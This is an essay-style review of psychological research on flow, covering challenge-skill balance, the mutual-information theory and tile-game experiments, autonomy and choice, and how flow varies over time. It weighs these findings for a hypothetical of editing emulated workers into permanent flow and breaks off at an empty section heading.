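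The best setting may also depend on how important the activity seems to the person doing it. In three studies that measured flow separately from challenge and skill, Engeser and Rheinberg (2008), in *Flow, performance and moderators of challenge-skill balance*, found only partial support for the idea that flow depends on balance between the two. The relationship changed with how important people thought the activity was. *Predictors of flow state in performing musicians* reports that, in research on students, flow was fairly high in unimportant tasks when skill matched the demands, but higher in important tasks when the students had skill to spare.

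Csikszentmihalyi's surgeons fit this pattern, since they knew exactly what to do and had a lot at stake. The pattern also means that two kinds of edit could interfere with each other. If task tuning has set the difficulty at which an emulation is most absorbed, and an appraisal edit then makes the job feel more important, the emulation might need easier work to stay as absorbed.

Corcos (2018) argues in *Being enjoyably challenged is the key to an enjoyable gaming experience* that whether people enjoy a challenge matters more than how hard it is. She used data from 42 people who played four rounds of the shooting game Halo 3. After each round, they rated its difficulty, how much they enjoyed that difficulty, how hard they concentrated and how much they enjoyed concentrating. In about two thirds of cases, whether players enjoyed the challenge determined whether the experience was pleasant.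 This result is nearly circular, because it uses one kind of enjoyment to predict another. But among players who concentrated hard, the method does distinguish those who enjoyed it, whom Corcos counts as being in flow, from those who did not, whom she counts as anxious.

The experiments probably disagree partly because they measure flow in different ways. A result about enjoyment in a board game need not contradict one about concentration in a visual test.

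### Flow as mutual information

Melnikoff, Carlson and Stillman (2022), in *A computational theory of the subjective experience of flow*, propose a more precise explanation, which does not require skill at all. Their informational theory of flow concerns the relationship between a means and an end. The means, *M*, is something a person tries to bring about, such as a dart hitting the bullseye. The end, *E*, is what the person hopes to get from it, such as a prize. The theory predicts that flow will rise with the mutual information between the two, which is how much learning one of them reduces uncertainty about the other:

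*I*(*M*;*E*) = *H*(*M*) − *H*(*M*|*E*)

*H* stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. *H*(*M*) is how unsure the player is, before throwing, whether the dart will hit. If the player expects to succeed with probability *p*, then

*H*(*M*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when *p* is 50%, as with a coin toss, and falls to zero when the player is certain to hit or certain to miss. *H*(*M*|*E*) is how unsure someone would still be about the throw after learning only whether the player got the prize. It is zero if every hit wins and every miss loses, because anyone who knows the prize result can then work out whether the throw hit. If the organisers hand out prizes at random, knowing the prize result doesn't help, so *H*(*M*|*E*) equals *H*(*M*) and the mutual information is zero. Flow can therefore be high only when players are unsure whether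 they will succeed and success makes a difference to what they get.

The table shows the mutual information for several rates of success. In the middle column, success or failure fully determines the outcome. In the last column, success brings the desired end 90% of the time and failure brings it 10% of the time.

| Chance of success | Bits if success settles the outcome | Bits with a 90/10 link |
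|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The theory therefore predicts that flow declines as someone masters a task that never changes. Someone who improves from a 50% success rate to 99% loses more than nine tenths of the mutual information. Frequent failure reduces it as much as frequent success does, since a 5% chance of success gives the same 0.29 bits as a 95% chance. The theory specifies only that flow increases with mutual information, not how steeply, so flow need not fall by the same proportion.

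Traditional flow theory also predicts boredom when skill outgrows a task. The two theories differ, though, on a job that stretches the worker's skill but has a result that hardly depends on how well the worker does it. Traditional theory predicts flow in that job if the goals and feedback are clear, while the informational theory predicts very little. Their predictions also differ for games of pure chance, where players have no skill to match to the challenge.

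### The tile game and the five experiments

Melnikoff and colleagues tested the theory with a tile game that let them control both the chance of success and the link between success and reward. A grey tile appears on a screen, and the player tries to press the spacebar before it disappears. If the player is fast enough, the tile changes colour. The game then either awards a jackpot, with a pleasant picture and usually ten cents, or shows an unpleasant picture and pays nothing.

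The researchers decided in advance how often each player would succeed. They made some tiles disappear after 250 milliseconds, which is too fast for almost anyone, and others after 750 milliseconds, which is easy. Players did not notice this and felt that they had been slightly too slow on some tiles and just in time on others. The researchers told them truthfully how likely a jackpot was after a hit and after a miss. After each game, players rated how immersive, engaging, engrossing and addictive it had been, and the average of these ratings was their flow score.

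In experiments 1 (365 people) and 2 (249 people), each person played two games of 50 tiles. The success rate ranged from 20% to 80%, and the chance that a hit brought the jackpot ranged from 60% to 100%. In both experiments, flow rose with mutual information. It rose with *H*(*M*) and fell with *H*(*M*|*E*), as the formula requires. The two effects did not differ significantly in size, although the difference was close to significant in experiment 1. Players did not feel better matched to the game when mutual information was higher. In experiment 2, they felt slightly worse matched, and they responded faster and more consistently.

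When mutual information was high in these two experiments, players also felt more in control, and a hit was worth more money to them compared with a miss. Experiment 3 separated these explanations. (Its sample is given as 236 people in the methods section but 244 in the results caption.) Players always had a 50% chance of hitting the tile, and a hit always won ten cents. A miss cost nothing in the neutral game and two cents in the punishment game. In the mixed game, a miss was equally likely to cost nothing or two cents, and the colour of the tile showed which.

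The neutral and punishment games each have 1 bit of mutual information. The mixed game has three possible results, with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, giving it 1.5 bits. As the theory predicts, the mixed game produced the most flow, by about 0.3 points on a nine-point scale, and the other two did not differ from each other. This is impressive because it is hard to see why anyone would expect, without the theory, that an occasional penalty would be more absorbing than no penalty or a regular one.

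In experiment 4, some of the 941 participants played the tile game and others only watched it. The watchers saw the same kinds of tiles and jackpots, with the same range of probabilities. Flow rose with mutual information among the players but not among the watchers. An uncertain event therefore does not seem to be enough to produce flow, and people also have to see it as something they are bringing about.

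Experiment 5 tested the theory on two traditional games. In it, 397 people played 50 rounds each of Rock, Paper, Scissors and of Odds vs. Evens, a game in which both sides choose one or two and the winner depends on whether the total is odd or even. Their computer opponent chose at random, so skill and effort made no difference. Rock, Paper, Scissors has three equally likely results and therefore log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, while Odds vs. Evens has two and therefore 1 bit. People rated Rock, Paper, Scissors about 0.6 points higher on both absorption and enjoyment.

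Flow did not rise with earnings in these experiments. In the first two, average earnings were unrelated to mutual information, and controlling for earnings did not remove the effect on flow. In experiment 3, the neutral game paid an average of 5 cents a tile and the punishment game 4 cents, but they were equally absorbing. The mixed game was more absorbing than the neutral one, although it paid only 4.5 cents. With three cents for a win and a one-cent penalty for a loss, Rock, Paper, Scissors paid about two thirds of a cent a round, and Odds vs. Evens paid one cent.

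### How far to trust the theory

The evidence is weaker for enjoyment than for absorption. In experiment 2, people rated games with more mutual information slightly higher on a five-question measure of enjoyment, but the difference was not significant. However, when asked which game they would rather play again, they were significantly more likely to choose the one with more mutual information. In experiment 3, people enjoyed the mixed game significantly more than the punishment game but not significantly more than the neutral one. In the last two experiments, enjoyment rose with mutual information. Melnikoff and colleagues also reanalysed their data in many ways, and the results for enjoyment depended more on the choice of analysis than the results for flow and attention did.

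Their flow score includes no question about whether people liked what they were doing, so in Abuhamdeh's terms they measured task involvement. The theory could correctly explain what holds a mind's attention without showing how good that mind feels.

Experiment 5 has a different problem, because it compares only two games. Rock, Paper, Scissors also has draws, offers an extra choice each round and may be more familiar than the other game, and any of these differences could make it more absorbing. Experiment 3 is more convincing because its three games were otherwise almost identical.

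*Explorers vs Owls* looks like a counterexample. Everyone who played the easy version won, so the result was hardly uncertain, yet they enjoyed it as much as anyone else. But they played only two full games and may not have realised that they were bound to win. They may also have cared about how many coins each move would gain. Melnikoff and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is hard to apply when there are many ways to think about a task, because *M* and *E* depend on how a person thinks about it. Outside very simple games, a defender of the theory could usually find some means and end that fitted the result.

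A rival explanation is that people enjoy learning, and that uncertainty matters only because it usually means there is something left to learn. Brändle and colleagues tested this idea with a guessing game. Their 98 participants went through a series of machines, trying to predict the next number each would produce, and could leave a machine whenever they liked after three guesses. They earned nothing extra for guessing well. Some machines produced nearly the same number every time and others were close to random. People stayed longest with machines whose numbers varied a little, with a variance of 1. Brändle and colleagues reason that people soon run out of things to learn from a predictable machine and can learn almost nothing from a very erratic one.

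The informational theory can also explain this result. Suppose the machines gave whole numbers, and a player always guessed the most common one and wanted to be right. With a variance of 1, the guess would be right about 38% of the time, which gives 0.96 bits of mutual information. The guess would be right about 89% of the time with a variance of 0.1 and about 13% of the time with a variance of 10, and both give only about half a bit. So both theories predict that people will prefer a moderately unpredictable machine.

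The two theories have different implications for permanent flow. If people need to learn, flow will end once they have learned everything a task can teach. If they need only uncertainty, a task with an unpredictable result could absorb them indefinitely. Rock, Paper, Scissors against a random opponent offers nothing to learn, yet people found it more absorbing than the game with less mutual information. That favours uncertainty, but the game ran for only 50 rounds, far too few to show that the interest would last. Melnikoff and colleagues speculate that people evolved to become immersed when mutual information is high because that is when they can learn which actions produce which results. If so, a random game may trigger a feeling that evolved to help people learn, even though it teaches them nothing.

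### Keeping a skilled worker uncertain

According to the informational theory, flow is highest when the worker fails half the time, but most employers want work that succeeds 99% of the time. An owner who accepted the theory would have to choose between maximizing the worker's flow and getting reliable work.

Skilled people can escape this problem by caring about something less certain than basic success, as the clerks did when they raced against their own earlier pace. A clerk who cares only about entering each record correctly, and does so 99% of the time, gets 0.08 bits from each record, whereas a clerk who wants to beat yesterday's time and has an even chance of doing so gets 1 bit from the result. Similarly, a surgeon whose patients nearly always recover can still be unsure whether the next stitch will be as neat as possible. Task tuning could therefore keep the job reliable while leaving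 the worker unsure of meeting their own standards, but those standards would have to keep rising as the worker improved.

The theory's probabilities are the ones the worker believes, so an appraisal edit could also keep an expert absorbed by making it expect to fail half the time. The tile game used a mild deception of this kind, since players thought their speed decided each result when the researchers had largely determined it. But players did miss about as often as they thought. An emulation that succeeded 99% of the time would soon notice that it rarely failed, unless the edit also stopped it from learning from its results. In many jobs, being unable to learn this way would make it worse at the work. Restarting from a snapshot would avoid the problem only if the saved mind was still unsure of itself and each copy stopped before it became confident.

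The experiments also suggest that flow can come from work that gives the worker almost nothing. In experiment 4, a jackpot was worth one cent. In the hand games, people developed no skill and could not improve their results through effort. In experiment 3, an occasional fine made the game more absorbing. The researchers use slot machines as an example of high mutual information. An owner therefore could not cite an emulation's absorption as proof that the job gave it anything worthwhile.

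The theory requires the worker to want something, since *E* is a desired end. If players had not cared about the jackpots, their key presses would have served no such end. The same would be true of an emulation that no longer cared how its work turned out, however uncertain the result. A permanent-flow edit would therefore have to keep the emulation wanting a result that its work might fail to achieve.

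## Studies of choice and obligation

A worker can care how a job turns out without having chosen to do it. The climbers, chess players and surgeons Csikszentmihalyi studied had all chosen the activities that absorbed them, and popular accounts of flow often make choice a requirement. According to the website Pursuit of Happiness, for example, "you must see the activity as voluntary" for flow to occur. If that is right, a permanent-flow edit might fail on emulations whose owners choose their work, unless it also changed how free the emulations felt.

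### Four meanings of "voluntary"

Doing something voluntarily can mean choosing the task, endorsing it (thinking it worth doing, whoever picked it), controlling how to do it, or being free to stop. People often have some of these without the others. A hospital might assign a nurse to a ward she did not choose, where she believes in the work and can resign at any time but follows a fixed procedure for nearly everything. A conscript who believes in the war may endorse a job that he neither chose nor can leave.

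Emulated workers could have any combination of the four. An owner who tunes an emulation's tasks takes over the choice of task but could still let it choose its methods. An appraisal edit that made the job seem important might produce endorsement. If somebody agrees to a job and then to being copied, every copy will remember choosing the work, even if none of them can stop.

Much of the relevant research comes from self-determination theory, which holds that people need autonomy, competence and relatedness (connection with others). Ryan, Duineveld and Di Domenico (2023) reviewed sixty meta-analyses that test its principles. In this theory, autonomy means acting with a sense of volition, which is closest to endorsing what one does, so people can feel autonomous while doing what a manager asked. Researchers usually measure autonomy by asking people how free they feel, and someone editing an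 emulated mind might be able to change that feeling directly.

### Autonomy and flow in ordinary jobs

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Antecedents and outcomes of work-related flow*, pooled 113 studies with 60,110 participants. Across 13 samples and 5,290 people, autonomy had a correlation of 0.40 with flow (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.47) after correction for unreliable questionnaires. The uncorrected correlation is 0.33, which means that autonomy and flow share about 11% of their variance.

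Many of these studies used a questionnaire that divides flow at work into absorption, enjoyment and intrinsic motivation. The table gives the corrected correlations for flow as a whole and for each part. "Challenges" are demands that can help a worker grow, such as complex tasks, and "hindrances" are demands that get in the way, such as an unclear role. An asterisk marks a correlation not significantly different from zero.

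| Feature of the job | Flow overall | Absorption | Enjoyment | Intrinsic motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Social support | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Challenges | 0.03* | 0.33 | 0.14* | 0.11 |
| Hindrances | 0.02* | 0.10* | −0.01* | 0.03* |

The overall figure for challenges is lower than the figure for any of the three parts, presumably because the figures come from different studies. If the separate figures are right, challenging work holds people's attention about as well as autonomy does but is not reliably more enjoyable. An owner who wanted only absorption could therefore make the work harder and ignore autonomy, but autonomy seems more likely to improve the worker's welfare.

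Part of the correlation with autonomy may come from the questionnaire, which counts intrinsic motivation as part of flow. People who do a job for its own sake will tend to say that they do it willingly. This can't be the whole explanation, because autonomy also correlates with absorption alone. Liu and colleagues also found no sign that the choice of questionnaire affected the link between flow and job resources, which include autonomy.

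It is harder to tell whether freedom leads to flow or flow leads to freedom. People who are often absorbed in their work may do it well and earn more freedom, or may just feel freer. *Flow at work and basic psychological needs*, a paper based on two weeks of experience sampling, proposes that flow improves well-being partly by satisfying the need for autonomy. If so, an owner might not have to give an emulation any freedom, because an emulation in flow would already feel free.

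Job autonomy usually means control over how and when to do the work, and the flow studies give further evidence that this freedom matters. Proactive behaviour had the highest correlation with flow, at 0.55, of the possible causes that Liu and colleagues examined. It includes redesigning one's tasks to make them more fun or more challenging. The estimate comes from only four samples and 876 people, with a confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.77, but it is consistent with what the clerks did when they made up games and raced against their earlier pace.

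More control does not suit everyone. In a study of highly educated British workers that Moneta (2017) describes in *Applications of Flow to Work*, people with high intrinsic motivation were more likely to find flow at work if their jobs gave them plenty of opportunity to be creative, while people with low intrinsic motivation were more likely to find it if their jobs gave them little. He suggests giving the second group tasks with every step laid out in advance. Fixed steps leave people less freedom, but they also make goals clear, which is one of the usual conditions for flow. *More direction but less freedom* (2024) examines how task rules affect intrinsic motivation.

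Employees seem to work more willingly when their managers support their autonomy, but they don't seem to feel less pressure. *Leader autonomy support in the workplace* (Slemp, Kern and colleagues, 2018) combined 72 studies with 32,870 people. Employees who thought their managers supported their autonomy had much more autonomous motivation, but the support was unrelated to controlled motivation (working because of pressure or rewards). Supportive managers might therefore help emulations to endorse their work without easing the pressure of a near-subsistence wage.

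Nearly all these workers could have resigned, though they would often have lost something by doing so. Surveys of employees therefore provide very little evidence about people who cannot leave, and an emulation might be unable to leave.

### Experiments that gave or withheld choice

An experimenter can let some people choose their tasks and assign tasks to others, but the people who choose may get tasks that suit them better. They might then enjoy those tasks more even if choosing itself had no effect on their enjoyment.

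Miron Zuckerman and colleagues dealt with much of this problem in a 1978 experiment. They let some students choose which puzzles to work on and how to divide their time among them. Each of the other students got the puzzles and times that one chooser had picked. In a later free period, the choosers spent more time on the puzzles than the other students did. Even this design does not completely isolate the feeling of choosing, because the other students were working on someone else's favourite puzzles rather than their own.

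In 2008 Erika Patall, Harris Cooper and Jorgianne Robinson pooled 41 studies and found that giving people a choice raised their intrinsic motivation by about 0.3 standard deviations. The effect was strongest for choices that made no difference to the task, such as which colour of pen to use. Some of the benefit must therefore come from the experience of choosing, which an owner could provide very easily.

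But an emulation with a dull job might get nothing from deciding on the details, and dull jobs are where an owner would most need choice to help. When people could choose aspects of a trivia game, their interest in it afterwards increased only if they already liked trivia games.

*Control of level of challenge and its effect on task persistence* reports a test based directly on flow theory, in which 81 four-year-olds tossed a bean bag through a target. Some chose how far away to stand, and the experimenter assigned the others an easy or a hard distance. Children who chose made more attempts than those assigned the hard distance, but only as many as those assigned the easy one. The thesis presents this as support for the value of choice, but perhaps four-year-olds simply like hitting the target. A better comparison would have given each child a distance that another child had chosen, as Zuckerman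 did with the puzzles.

These experiments mostly measured whether people carried on or wanted to do more, which is evidence of interest but does not establish how absorbed they were. The sessions were also short, and an emulation that picked the colour of its virtual pen every morning for ten years might stop noticing that it had a choice.

### Games and tests

In *The Importance of Challenge for the Enjoyment of Intrinsically Motivated, Goal-Directed Activities*, Abuhamdeh and Csikszentmihalyi (2012) examined whether people's reason for doing something changes how much they enjoy being challenged by it. They first studied internet chess players, who enjoyed a game more when they found it challenging, when their opponent was stronger than they were, and when the result was close.

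Abuhamdeh and Csikszentmihalyi's second study used experience sampling, with data from 1,109 young people according to Pursuit of Happiness' *Comprehensive review of each key study*. It compared 1,145 moments when participants were pursuing a goal for its own sake with 1,860 when they had some other reason, such as a test or an assignment. Challenge was more strongly associated with enjoyment when they were pursuing the goal for its own sake. This may be why Liu and colleagues found so little connection between challenging work and enjoyment, since people do much of their work because they have to.

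The same review credits the paper with a more striking result, that people choose more challenging activities when these are framed as games rather than as tests or assignments. This would interest an owner, who could easily call a job a game, but it probably should not be counted as a finding of Abuhamdeh and Csikszentmihalyi. Neither of the paper's two studies gave people the same task under different names, and the review describes the result as consistent with earlier research.

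The most likely origin is an experiment that Susan Harter published in 1978. Children solved anagrams either as a game or for letter grades, and those working for grades chose easier anagrams and showed less pleasure in them. Butler and Nisan (1986) cite her experiment as evidence that expecting a grade affects children's motivation much as other external rewards do. They argue that grades that rank pupils against each other mainly serve to control them and give little useful information.

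Later results are mixed. In *Challenge seeking*, Jagacinski, Kumar and Kokkinou (2008) had people choose the difficulty of ten problems. After neutral instructions, people at first preferred a moderate level, but women chose differently after instructions that put their ability at stake. *The Effect of Level of Task Difficulty on Children's Intrinsic Motivation* reports an experiment in which fifth and sixth graders used an educational computer program. Instructions that stressed reaching a set goal did not lead them to choose easier levels, contrary to the researcher's prediction.

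Even Harter's result is about judgement more than choice. An adult gave both groups the anagrams, and both could choose how hard to make them, but only one group had something to lose by failing. If being judged puts people off hard tasks, an owner could help by letting emulations fail without penalty, even while assigning all their work. That would be difficult in an economy where an emulation's survival depended on its output. Calling the job a game would not remove the penalty, and an emulation that believed it was a game would be mistaken about its situation.

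### Flow among people who could not leave

In his 1990 book, Csikszentmihalyi describes prisoners who found flow under extreme compulsion. Alexander Solzhenitsyn composed verse in his head while standing in a column of prisoners as guards shouted at them, and wrote that at such moments he felt free and happy. The designer Eva Zeisel, whom Stalin's police held in Moscow's Lubyanka prison, played chess against herself in her head and memorised poems she had made up. In a Hungarian jail, prisoners spent more than a year on a contest to translate a Walt Whitman poem, secretly passing nominations and votes from cell to cell.

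If these accounts are accurate, flow does not require the freedom to leave. But they come from people who survived, kept their sanity and later told the story well, and several were unusually gifted. We can't tell from them how many prisoners tried the same thing and failed. The prisoners had also chosen the activities that absorbed them. Nobody ordered Zeisel to play chess, and she could stop whenever she liked. She had lost one kind of freedom and kept the other three, whereas an emulation whose owner assigned all its work might also lose the choice of task.

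A closer parallel would be flow in the forced labour itself. The most famous example is a fictional prisoner in Solzhenitsyn's *One Day in the Life of Ivan Denisovich*, who becomes so absorbed in building a wall that he keeps working after the signal to stop. Solzhenitsyn had laid bricks in a labour camp, so he probably knew the feeling, but a scene in a novel is very weak evidence that forced labourers often had it. The prisoner also takes pride in deciding how to lay each block, a choice the guards don't care about.

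Csikszentmihalyi's factory workers are better evidence about dull work than about compulsion, because Joe the welder and Rico Medellin, who worked on an assembly line, could have resigned. Both found their own ways of making the job interesting, but they were exceptional. Csikszentmihalyi reports that Joe's fellow welders saw the job as a burden to escape as soon as possible. The pager study found plenty of flow among blue-collar workers, but it measured flow as high challenge combined with high skill, and people can hate a demanding job they are good at.

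More systematic evidence comes from a pilot study of 177 workers by Moneta and de Fraga. They expected that workers who thought their managers supported their autonomy would generally be more engaged, but found no such connection among workers who were often in flow. Moneta concludes that these people can engage with their work even in poor conditions, and recommends them to companies that are "in dire straits". Optimists about emulations have the same kind of selection in mind, though their motive is more cheerful.

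More importantly for the worker, flow in the pilot also weakened the link between managers' support and two of the needs in self-determination theory, competence and relatedness. It did not detectably weaken the link with the third, autonomy. So high-flow workers under controlling managers may have been as engaged as anyone else and still felt less free. The study was small and correlational, but it is a reason not to treat an emulation's engagement as a sign that it does not mind its lack of freedom.

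The board-game experiment by Cutting and colleagues offers a little indirect evidence about the freedom to stop. They worried that their paid players might have felt obliged to play, but the players reported high enjoyment. About three quarters still stopped once they had earned their payment. Some presumably had better things to do, and people can enjoy a game for seven minutes without wanting to play longer. An owner who knew only that the players had enjoyed themselves would have been wrong to keep most of them playing.

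### What an edited feeling of freedom could replace

Autonomy may matter only because people feel it, in which case an editor could give an emulation the feeling and assign it any task. The evidence for short periods leans toward this view. Choices about trivial details increase people's motivation, and workers' perceived autonomy is usually what predicts their flow and motivation. In the tile game, too, players' feeling that they were causing the results seemed to be what mattered.

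Autonomy might also help by letting people leave bad tasks, but these studies could hardly have detected this, because experimenters give people short and harmless tasks. Outside the laboratory, people who dislike chess give it up, so a psychologist who later samples chess players will find that they enjoy it. Some of the high enjoyment in hobbies must come from this sorting.

The effect of sorting could be large. Suppose a worker's enjoyment of different tasks is normally distributed and the worker can drop the less enjoyable half. Average enjoyment of the remaining tasks is then √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations above the average for all tasks. An edit that made every task feel chosen might raise enjoyment of all of them a little, but the worker would still have to do the less enjoyable half. If the edit also made the worker less inclined to complain, the owner would lose the easiest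 way to find out which tasks those were.

Existing studies cannot separate these two benefits, because people who feel free to leave a job usually can leave. A direct test would vary the feeling of freedom independently of the actual freedom to leave. It would need to last months and include some tasks bad enough to be worth leaving. Some participants would have to wrongly believe that they could quit, and an ethics committee is unlikely to allow that for long. An owner could run the test on copies of an emulation, but that would raise the same ethical problem.

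Giving emulations a real right to stop would preserve both benefits, but permanent flow could make the right useless. To use it, an emulation would have to step back from its task and consider whether to continue, and people in flow rarely think about themselves. An emulation would need regular breaks from flow to decide, and its owner would have to accept that it might not go back.

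## Studies of flow over time: duration, variety and growth

Human workers drop out of flow when they get hungry, finish a task or have to answer the phone. An emulation might have no such interruptions. Whether it could then stay in flow depends on why human flow ends. If the only causes are interruptions and tired bodies, an engineer could remove them. But if the experience itself depends on change, an undisturbed mind might soon stop feeling flow.

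### How long flow lasts

Researchers often call flow short-lived, but they have not established how long a typical episode lasts. The longest examples come from anecdotes. Csikszentmihalyi describes Pam Davis, a young lawyer who becomes so absorbed while in the library that she forgets lunch and doesn't notice she is hungry until it is dark outside. That suggests several hours of flow, but people in flow misjudge time, and she may have gone in and out of flow all afternoon.

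Pager and diary studies can't measure episodes either, because the signals usually come hours apart. Two high scores in a row could come from one long episode or two short ones. These studies do show that flow varies a great deal, though. Ceja and Navarro Cid (2011), in *Dynamic patterns of flow in the workplace*, analysed 6,981 reports from 60 employees, who answered questions six times a day for three weeks. They compared each person's record with artificial ones to see whether the ups and downs followed an underlying rule. For 75% of the workers the pattern was mathematically chaotic, meaning that it follows a rule but tiny differences grow so quickly that nobody can predict it far ahead. High flow was associated with chaotic patterns, so workers with plenty of flow did not generally have steady levels of it. About 116 reports per person is a short record for telling chaos from noise,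 so the evidence that flow varies greatly is stronger than the evidence that the variation is chaotic.

Reuteler-Maggio, Ceja and Navarro, in *A Closer Look at the Challenge-Skills Relationship*, cite a meta-analysis in which an average of 71.5% of the variance in flow lay within people rather than between them, with studies ranging from 47% to 95%. The averages for engagement at work and for positive emotions were a little under half. Some of the variance within people is error in the questionnaires, but if the figure is roughly right, it limits what a trait edit could do. Suppose such an edit raised an emulation's average flow two standard deviations above that of the average person, higher than about 98% of people, and left its ups and downs at their normal size. If flow is normally distributed, the emulation would still fall below the average person's usual level about 10% of the time.

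*Go with the Flow, but Keep it Stable?*, a diary study of workers, cites evidence that flow rises and falls during the day with the body's circadian rhythm. An engineer could presumably stop or reset a simulated body clock, so this source of variation need not prevent permanent flow.

Flow may also start and stop suddenly. Ceja and Navarro have modelled it with a cusp catastrophe, a kind of equation in which a smooth change in conditions can produce a jump. In its standard form, the possible levels of flow, *y*, are the solutions of

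*y*³ − *by* − *a* = 0

In their version, *b* depends on challenge and *a* on skill. When *b* is below zero, flow has only one possible level for each value of *a*, and it changes smoothly as skill changes. When *b* is 3, flow has two stable levels, one high and one low, for every value of *a* between −2 and 2. A worker who starts at the low level jumps to the high one only when *a* rises above 2, and then stays there until *a* falls below −2.

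If flow works like this, a worker on a hard task could stay in flow while conditions drifted a little, which would make tasks easier to tune. But once the worker dropped out, restoring the earlier conditions might not bring flow back. Reuteler-Maggio and colleagues report that the cusp model explained 53% of the variance in an earlier study, compared with 31% for a linear model. In their own analysis, the figures were 48% and 35%. This is only modest support for sudden jumps, since a more flexible curve will usually fit better, and reports taken hours apart can't show a jump as it happens.

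### Steady flow and creative work

An owner might not mind if flow varied, as long as the work was good. The 44 full-time employees in *Go with the Flow, but Keep it Stable?* reported their flow at 10 a.m., 1 p.m. and 4 p.m. for five working days. At the end of each day, they also rated how original and useful their work had been. The researchers measured how much each person's flow varied by taking the standard deviation of their daily flow averages.

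People rated their work as more creative on days when they had more flow than usual. One extra point on the five-point flow scale went with 1.14 extra points on the seven-point creativity scale. People with more variable flow rated their work as less creative overall, even after the researchers controlled for their average flow. But they were the only ones who rated their work as more creative on high-flow days. Among people with steady flow, more flow went with slightly lower creativity ratings, though this was not statistically significant.

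The study counted workers as steady if their daily averages were about the same, even if their flow was mediocre every day or came and went every hour. Each person had at most five daily averages, so one bad day could make a worker look variable. The study gives an owner some reason to keep a worker's flow similar from day to day, but almost no guidance on whether to keep it constant within a day.

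### Seeing a difficulty and mastering it

*Seeing and mastering difficulty* (Baumann and Scheffer, 2010) offers a reason why flow might have to fluctuate from moment to moment. Its affective change hypothesis holds that flow in demanding tasks comes from moving between low and high positive feeling. The hypothesis is based on the psychologist Julius Kuhl's theory of personality.

Suppose a climber reaches a stretch of rock with no obvious hold. Seeing the difficulty briefly lowers her positive feeling, although she need not be frightened. The drop activates what Kuhl calls intention memory, which keeps her aim in mind, lets her work out possible moves and stops her from grabbing the first hold she sees. While it restrains her, she can plan but not climb. When she finds a route that she expects to work, her positive feeling returns. This lifts the restraint, and she carries out the plan in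 one smooth movement. The process repeats when she meets the next difficulty.

The cycle needs both halves. Someone who felt good but saw no difficulty would just follow habits, and someone who saw the difficulty but never regained the good feeling would go on planning without acting. Baumann and Scheffer think that people can restore their good feeling quickly and without noticing, which would explain why climbers remember the whole climb as fun.

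Baumann and Scheffer tested the hypothesis by studying personality. They reasoned that people drawn to flow should have both a trait that lowers positive feeling and one that helps restore it. To find out who was drawn to flow, they asked students to make up a story about each of 15 pictures. They scored a story for flow if its main character was absorbed in a challenge and felt good about it.

Baumann and Scheffer studied 40 business students, 145 psychology students in Rochester, New York, and 60 more in Osnabrück, Germany. In all three groups, students who kept their distance from other people told more flow stories if they also enjoyed mastering hard things. Among more sociable students, enjoying mastery did not have this effect. The result was the same when introversion was used in place of distance from others, but not when neuroticism, a tendency towards negative feelings, was used.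 Baumann and Scheffer conclude that losing and regaining good feelings matters, rather than a rise and fall in bad ones.

Two of the studies measured more than personality. The business students spent a day on outdoor team tasks, such as building a bridge on a lake and climbing a giant ladder, and the researchers stopped them four times to ask about their flow. Those who had told flow stories reported more flow than the others. But only eight of the 40 had told any, so this result depends on very few people.

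The Osnabrück students did a version of the Stroop task, in which they pressed a key for the colour of a word's ink while ignoring a different colour that the word named. The conflict slowed them by 181 milliseconds after they had read a neutral word, but by only 23 milliseconds, which was not significant, after they had read a reminder of one of their own successes. The students who had told flow stories benefited most. After a reminder of success, they were 64 milliseconds faster on the conflicting words than on plain rows of Xs, while the other students were 47 milliseconds slower. This fits the idea that a difficult intention and a lift in mood together make action smooth, but the task measured reactions lasting a second or two, not the experience of flow.

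All this evidence is indirect, as Baumann and Scheffer acknowledge. They inferred people's feelings from their traits and never recorded anyone's feelings falling and recovering during a task. A simpler explanation for the personality results is that people who like both solitude and hard problems have more reason to imagine somebody happily absorbed in such a problem.

Baumann and Scheffer do not know whether people alternate between difficulty and mastery or keep both in mind at once, and this is the most important gap for the permanent-flow edit. If people keep both in mind, an engineer might be able to hold a brain in that combined state. If they alternate, holding the brain in any one state would stop the process that produces flow. A climber, for example, would either hesitate forever or feel confident about nothing in particular.

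### A game that speeds up and stops

Baumann, Lürig and Engeser (2016) tested changing demands experimentally in *Flow and enjoyment beyond skill-demand balance*. Game designers already build tension and release into games. The designer Nicole Lazzaro describes a sequence in which players become so frustrated that they nearly quit, feel a burst of pride when they succeed, and then relax until the frustration starts again.

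The experiment used a running game in which players jumped and crouched to catch flies and avoid bees. Each of the 93 participants played one version for 12 minutes, in three four-minute levels. The constant-balance version kept adjusting its speed to the player's performance over the previous eight seconds. In the second version, each level ran slowly for two minutes and fast for 96 seconds, then showed a scene for 24 seconds while the player rested. The third version was slightly too hard because each level ran fast for 216 seconds before the same rest.

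The table gives the average ratings on seven-point scales. For difficulty, 4 means "just right".

| Version | Difficulty | Flow | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant balance | 4.02 | 4.85 | 4.39 |
| Slow, fast, rest | 4.29 | 5.18 | 5.21 |
| Fast, rest | 4.82 | 5.39 | 4.53 |

Players rated the difficulty of the constantly balanced version almost exactly right, but that version ranked last for both flow and enjoyment. Compared with it, the fast version produced significantly more flow, and the slow-and-fast version produced significantly more enjoyment. No other differences were significant. The flow scale did not measure enjoyment, so an owner who used it to choose the most absorbing version might pick the fast one and miss most of the extra enjoyment from the slow-and-fast one.

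Changing demands also seemed to make up for a difference in personality. In the constant-balance game, people who tend to persist with a task scored about 5.3 for flow, and those who tend to drift away scored about 4.1. In the fast version, both groups scored about 5.2. Baumann and colleagues suggest that persistent people can create the missing variation by looking ahead for new challenges and then concentrating on those they can manage. If so, an owner might get some of the benefit of a trait edit by designing a better task instead.

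Both changing versions included rests and the constant-balance version had none, so the players may have benefited from the change of pace, the rest or both. Baumann and colleagues cite other research in which people had more flow after they had recovered from earlier work, so rest alone could plausibly explain some of the effect. If only the change of pace helped, an emulation could work without stopping as long as its tasks kept changing, but if the rest helped, it would need time off.

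### Growing skill and the need for harder tasks

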